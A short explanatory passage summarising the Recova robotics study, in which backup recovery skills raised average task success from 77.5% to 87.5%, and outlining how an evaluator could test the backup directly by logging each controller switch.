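*Recova* (2026) gave a robot separate recovery skills for when its main controller failed. Average success rose from 77.5% to 87.5%, cutting the failure rate by 44%. The gain was 15 points each on stacking rings and packing a pencil box, where one misplaced piece blocks the remaining steps, but only 5 points each on two tasks with mahjong tiles. The main controller already succeeded at least 80% of the time on the mahjong tasks, so there were fewer failures to rescue.

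These overall success rates include runs in which the recovery method never had to act. To test the backup directly, an evaluator would save the robot's state at every switch and measure how often the backup reached a safe state and stayed there. As with human takeovers, the evaluator would also need to count failures in which no switch occurred.
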